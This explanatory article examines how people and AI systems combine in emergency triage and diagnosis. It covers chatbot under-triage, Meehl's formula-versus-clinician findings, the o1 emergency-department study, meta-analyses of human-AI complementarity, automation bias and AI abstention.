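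People need some knowledge of their condition to judge a chatbot's advice about emergency care. Someone with asthma whose doctor has explained when an attack needs hospital treatment can reject a recommendation to wait. Someone having a first attack probably can't, much like a visitor following a robot through an unfamiliar building. The people who could benefit most from a chatbot's advice therefore often struggle to notice when it is wrong.

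Doctors disagree about how patients should use chatbots. Robert Wachter of the University of California, San Francisco, told Riddle that he encourages patients to use them because they are much better than nothing and better than asking a relative. Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School recommends them before or after a doctor's appointment but discourages people from using them to triage an emergency. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, thinks human clinicians are still better at real-world triage. For somebody who can't reach a clinician, Wachter's comparison with a relative or no help is fairer than a comparison with clinicians. But in the Oxford trial, chatbots from 2024 did no better than whatever source people chose for themselves.

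### When a chatbot advises waiting

The break-even rule can help someone decide whether to accept a chatbot's reassurance. Suppose staying at home with a real emergency does 50 times as much harm as a needless trip to hospital. Going is then worthwhile if the chance of an emergency is above 1/(50 + 1), or about 2%.

In this example, 1,000 people have symptoms that give each of them a 10% chance of an emergency. A chatbot correctly tells the 900 without an emergency to wait, but it also tells some of the 100 with an emergency to wait. The table uses three of the under-triage rates from the tests above.

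| Emergencies missed | People told to wait who are in danger | Chance of an emergency after being told to wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | About 6 of 906 | 0.6% |
| 17% | 17 of 917 | 1.9% |
| 50% | 50 of 950 | 5.3% |

At the lowest rate, waiting is reasonable. At 17% the decision is very close, and at 50% everyone should go to hospital whatever the chatbot recommends. The 10% and the factor of 50 are only illustrations. People with more alarming symptoms would need a more reliable chatbot before they could rely much on its reassurance. Leaving out an important symptom would also raise the miss rate.

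Someone who follows a chatbot's mistaken advice to go to hospital usually loses an evening and may face a large bill. It is therefore sensible to act on a chatbot's warning even if it is probably wrong, but to be much slower to dismiss a serious worry because of its reassurance. Across millions of users, needless visits could crowd emergency departments and delay other patients' care, but one person deciding about their own chest pain can reasonably give that little weight.

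### Calling for help first

The Mount Sinai researchers advise people to seek care directly, without relying solely on a chatbot, if they have worsening or worrying symptoms such as chest pain, shortness of breath, a severe allergic reaction or a change in mental state. For thoughts of self-harm, they recommend contacting 988 or going to an emergency department.

In a life-threatening emergency, the standard official advice is to call the emergency number straight away, which is 911 in the US and 999 in the UK. This matters most when someone has collapsed, because a dispatcher can send an ambulance and give a bystander first-aid instructions. A chatbot might give correct instructions, but someone would still need to call for an ambulance. In a cardiac arrest, even a short exchange of typed messages is a dangerous delay, so it is better to ask a chatbot how to do CPR before an emergency happens.

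## Whether people with AI do better than either alone

Some doctors believe that human clinicians are still better than chatbots at triage. If they are right, the clinician should decide, but there is a case for letting the software decide if it is better. Most organisations avoid this choice by showing a person the software's advice and letting them decide, hoping that the two together will do better than either alone. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) call this result *complementarity* in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, and see achieving it as the main challenge. In experiments, people with AI do better on average than people without it, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better.

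### Meehl's case for the formula

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of making predictions from facts about a person. In the clinical method, an expert weighs the facts in their head. In the statistical method, a formula or table combines them the same way every time. About 20 studies had compared the two, and in all of them the statistical method did at least as well as the experts.

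*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes the much larger pooled analysis that Kahneman and Klein later cited. Clinicians did better than the formula in only 8 of 136 studies. In most of the studies, the clinicians had all the information the formula used and more. Their training and experience made little difference. The full report of the analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* by Grove, Zald and colleagues, puts the formulas' average advantage at about 10%.

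One early study compared ways of predicting how 343 patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. A scale that added up 30 ratings of each patient's history and condition was right for about 81% of them, while the hospital's psychiatrists were right for about 45%. But people had to make those ratings first, and some of the ratings were quite impressionistic. Meehl's argument is therefore about who should combine the facts, and a person may still be the best at collecting them. In an emergency, collecting the facts is often harder than combining them, as when a dispatcher has to find out whether a patient is breathing or gasping.

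Grove and Meehl also reject the reply that an expert can use both methods because they complement each other. They think this compromise sounds plausible but avoids the practical question. If the formula and the doctor give different answers about whether a patient can go home, the hospital has to follow one of them.

### An AI model and two doctors in Boston

A widely reported study seemed to extend Meehl's result to emergency medicine. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, used the records of 76 patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They asked two senior physicians and OpenAI's language model o1 to suggest diagnoses from what the records contained at three stages of each patient's visit. Two other physicians scored the suggestions without knowing which came from AI. When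 asked to guess, they nearly always said they couldn't tell.

| Exact or very close diagnosis | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| At triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After seeing the emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 diagnosed 51 patients correctly, while the better physician diagnosed 42. The gap was widest at this stage, when the records contained the least information, and narrowed as more came in.

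This is good evidence that the model could offer a useful second opinion from a written record, but much weaker evidence about live emergency care. Nobody in the experiment saw or treated a patient, and two physicians can't represent the whole profession. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that emergency department decisions are often about urgency, immediate treatment and where the patient should go, rather than the exact diagnosis. A doctor who can't yet tell whether chest pain comes from the heart or the lungs may still correctly treat it as urgent.

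The average could also hide dangerous mistakes. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield objected that the researchers hadn't analysed which patients the model got wrong. On a separate set of teaching cases, a preview version of o1 was not significantly better than doctors at listing diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. In eWeek's *OpenAI's o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*, Brodeur warned that a model could get the diagnosis right and still recommend unnecessary tests that might harm the patient.

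The study may understate what current models can do. It first appeared in December 2024, under the bolder title *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, and newer models have since replaced o1, the model it tested. Brodeur and colleagues expect the newer models to do as well or better.

### Doctors who could consult the model

None of the physicians in the Boston experiment worked with o1, so the experiment doesn't show how well a doctor and the model would do together. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier randomised trial, gave some doctors access to GPT-4 and others only conventional resources. Brodeur and colleagues report median scores from six diagnostic cases of 92% for GPT-4 alone, 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for doctors without it. Much like the public in the Oxford chatbot trial,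 the doctors gained almost nothing from having a very good model available.

On five cases about how to manage a patient, however, doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 41%, close to the 42% that GPT-4 scored alone, while doctors without it scored 34%. Xing suspects that the doctors were unconsciously deferring to the AI. That is possible, but they could have scored about the same as GPT-4 while giving different answers.

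### What the pooled experiments show

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The researchers expressed the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

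The same team published an update in October 2026, limited to generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). It pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new, but only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone.

| People with AI, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

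All four differences were statistically significant. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the loss in the 2024 analysis disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. This might have meant that newer combinations of people and AI were catching up, but the update makes that less likely.

In the 2024 analysis, the result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people were better, combining them with the AI produced better results than either alone (+0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own answer.

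The gain from adding AI when people were better than the AI now looks less secure. In the update, people with AI did much better than people alone when the AI was stronger, but not when the people were stronger. Dividing the work seemed to help, since combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task than when both made the whole decision. But the researchers were comparing different experiments, so they can't show that the division caused the improvement.

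Comparing the combination with the better of the person or the AI alone is also a demanding test, because researchers learn from the results which was better, while an ambulance service has to choose in advance, perhaps for a mix of cases in which each is sometimes better. The averages also cover very different tasks. In the update, AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers made only small checks.

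Few of these experiments resemble an emergency. The 2024 analysis mixed doctors with students and paid online workers, and some of its tasks, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, were far removed from emergency work. In the update, online workers benefited less from AI than other participants, so the averages may understate what professionals gain. The Swedish ambulance trial is a rare test of professionals making real decisions, and it fits the overall pattern. Dispatchers did better with the software's advice than without it, but worse than if they had always followed it.

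Most of the experiments were also too short to show whether people lose skill when they use AI and so contribute less. Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring this as a "skilling effect" by taking the software away from people who have been using it and comparing them with people who never had it.

### When a second judge helps

A worked example shows why a combination can do better or worse than its parts. Suppose that an AI system judges correctly whether a patient needs emergency care in 80 of every 100 cases, and a nurse does so in 70. The nurse judges first, then sees the AI's answer and makes the final decision. When the two agree, the nurse sticks with that answer. The number of correct decisions is then

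both right + (s × only the AI right) + (k × only the nurse right),

where s and k are the two rates that Schemmer and colleagues used: s for switching to correct advice, and k for keeping a correct judgement against wrong advice. The result also depends on how far the nurse's errors overlap with the AI's.

| Out of 100 cases | Errors are unrelated | Nurse makes all the AI's errors, plus 10 more |
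|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 70 |
| Only the AI right | 24 | 10 |
| Only the nurse right | 14 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 20 |
| **Correct decisions if s and k are 100%** | 94 | 80 |
| **If both are 75%** | 84.5 | 77.5 |
| **If both are 50%** | 75 | 75 |

If the errors are unrelated and the nurse picks the right answer in three-quarters of the disagreements, the nurse and the AI together get 84.5 cases right, more than either gets alone. If the nurse picks correctly only half the time, they get 75, halfway between the nurse's score and the AI's, so the hospital would do better to let the AI decide. To improve on the AI, the nurse has to pick the right answer in more than 63% of the disagreements, because the AI is right in 24 of the 38.

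In the right-hand column, the nurse is never right when the AI is wrong, so having the nurse decide can only lower accuracy. Most real pairs probably fall between the two columns. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that people and AI may make similar judgements because they rely on the same literature, data or assumptions. In Copenhagen, the software and the dispatchers tended to miss the same cardiac arrests.

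Professionals may be good at rejecting wrong advice but poor at accepting correct advice. In the experiment with injured children, emergency care providers kept a correct answer 94% of the time when the advice was wrong, but switched from a wrong answer to correct advice only 23% of the time. A nurse with those rates, whose errors were unrelated to the AI's, would get about 75 cases right, five more than the nurse alone and five fewer than the AI alone.

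Vaccaro and colleagues describe two real tasks from one experiment, in which the AI was right 73% of the time on both:

| | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If people's errors and the AI's were unrelated, then when only the person or only the AI was right, people sided with the right one about 60% of the time for hotel reviews and 86% for birds. Always siding with the AI would have been right in 69% of those hotel review cases.

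People's ability to judge an AI's advice may matter more than the quality of the AI. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that even a fairly weak model significantly improved people's performance, and suggests that people benefit when they draw information out of the AI, check it for errors and rely on it only as far as it deserves. But experienced staff can't always do this. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes experiments in which misleading AI predictions led nurses to misclassify emergencies that they handled easily without AI. The nurses did not reliably tell which predictions were right.

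Where people can't tell when the machine is wrong, the best policy may be to follow whichever of the two is more accurate on average. The rule that pilots must obey TCAS is based on similar reasoning. But accuracy isn't the only consideration, because it counts a needless ambulance and a missed heart attack as equal mistakes.

A hospital could also respond whenever either the nurse or the AI flags an emergency, so that nobody has to decide which to believe. If the AI detects 80% of emergencies, the nurse detects 70% and their errors are unrelated, together they miss 6% (20% of 30%). But if each also raises a false alarm for 10% of other patients, together they do so for 19%. Because of the extra false alarms, this arrangement suits a quick bedside check better than a risky treatment.

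### A little knowledge of AI

People's experience with AI also affects how they use its advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the automation bias curve*, tested about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

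People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little more knowledge were more prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

If emergency staff follow the same pattern, a short introduction to AI could make them more likely to accept wrong advice. But the researchers compared people who already differed in knowledge and didn't train anybody. Only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, so the study may have included few real experts.

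Liking AI may carry a similar risk. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people to tell real faces from computer-generated ones, with guidance that was right only half the time. Among those who believed the guidance came from AI, people with more positive attitudes to AI did worse. Trust in other people made no difference among those who believed the guidance came from humans.

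Research on these questions in emergencies is at an early stage. *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaborative Decision-Making in Emergencies* (2026) proposes Relative Advantage Theory to explain how people make decisions with AI in an emergency. Its initial evidence is consistent with the theory's core assumptions, but may also be consistent with other theories.

### West Point cadets and the public

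In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country study who were also aged 25 or under and had attended university.

In the easier rounds, participants could check the advice against a picture guide. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these rounds and the public in 9.0%, counting rounds in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow it (an estimated 8.3% against 18.2%, after adjustment for age, sex, knowledge of AI and performance in practice). The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested (8.5% against 4.6%), while this description made little difference to the public.

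Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of cases. These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers say they counted only advice that contradicted a participant's first answer, but their totals are about what one would expect if they had counted every easy round with AI advice. Each of the 236 cadets had five easy rounds with a four-in-nine chance of AI advice, so about 524 rounds should have included it, and the researchers counted 516. If they did count every such round, participants who were already right and kept their answer when the AI agreed were counted as rejecting its advice.

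The cadets' lower rate of following wrong advice is more convincing, but it doesn't prove that military training was the cause. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% right in practice, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing. Adjusting for practice scores may not fully account for this difference. Knowledge of AI didn't significantly predict who followed wrong advice in this comparison, so the study doesn't support simply teaching people more about AI. The experiment in which students saw a life-support aid fail during training is better evidence that training can change reliance, because the researchers controlled who had that experience.

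The cadets are future officers, but they were answering a 12-minute online survey for a little course credit. An officer who has to identify a real aircraft might be more careful, or too frightened to check.

### Pauses and systems that decline to advise

A system could make people pause before they accept its advice. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs for reducing automation bias encourage people to question the advice and check it independently. A pause gives people time to do this, but they may not use it. In Rastogi and colleagues' experiment, people with more time were better at moving away from a wrong AI prediction. There seems to be little direct evidence on compulsory pauses in emergencies.

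A pause does more harm in some emergencies than in others. If the chance of surviving a cardiac arrest falls by about 10% for every minute without CPR, a ten-second pause lowers it by about a sixth of that. A pilot who receives a TCAS instruction 35 seconds before the closest approach would lose more than a quarter of the remaining time to the same pause.

An AI can also give no advice in some cases, which researchers call *abstention*. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to this in an online experiment about personal finance. One group received AI advice on every decision, while the other used an AI that sometimes declined to give any. Participants never found out whether they or the AI had been right.

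People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the AI's advice when it sometimes abstained. Other participants tended to accept less. Wolczynski and colleagues think that self-rated experts find it tiring to keep comparing the AI's advice with their own judgement, and that abstention gives them a rest. Self-rated experts also tended to accept less advice as the experiment went on, a decline that resembles alert fatigue among hospital staff, and abstention reduced it. An exploratory analysis suggested that abstention also made their decisions more accurate.

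The researchers made the AI abstain at random, and its advice was always sound. The experiment therefore measured how people react to a selective adviser without the main benefit designers hope for, that the AI withholds its worst advice. It also can't show whether the self-rated experts would also have accepted more bad advice. Participants didn't have to be financial professionals, and nobody's safety was at stake.

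Withholding advice when the AI is unsure could be more dangerous in an emergency. A doctor can fall back on their own training, but a bystander may have no other guidance. People may also mistake silence for reassurance. If a sepsis system shows nothing both when it is unsure and when it detects no danger, a nurse may wrongly conclude that the patient is safe. Systems should therefore show on the screen when they are declining to advise.
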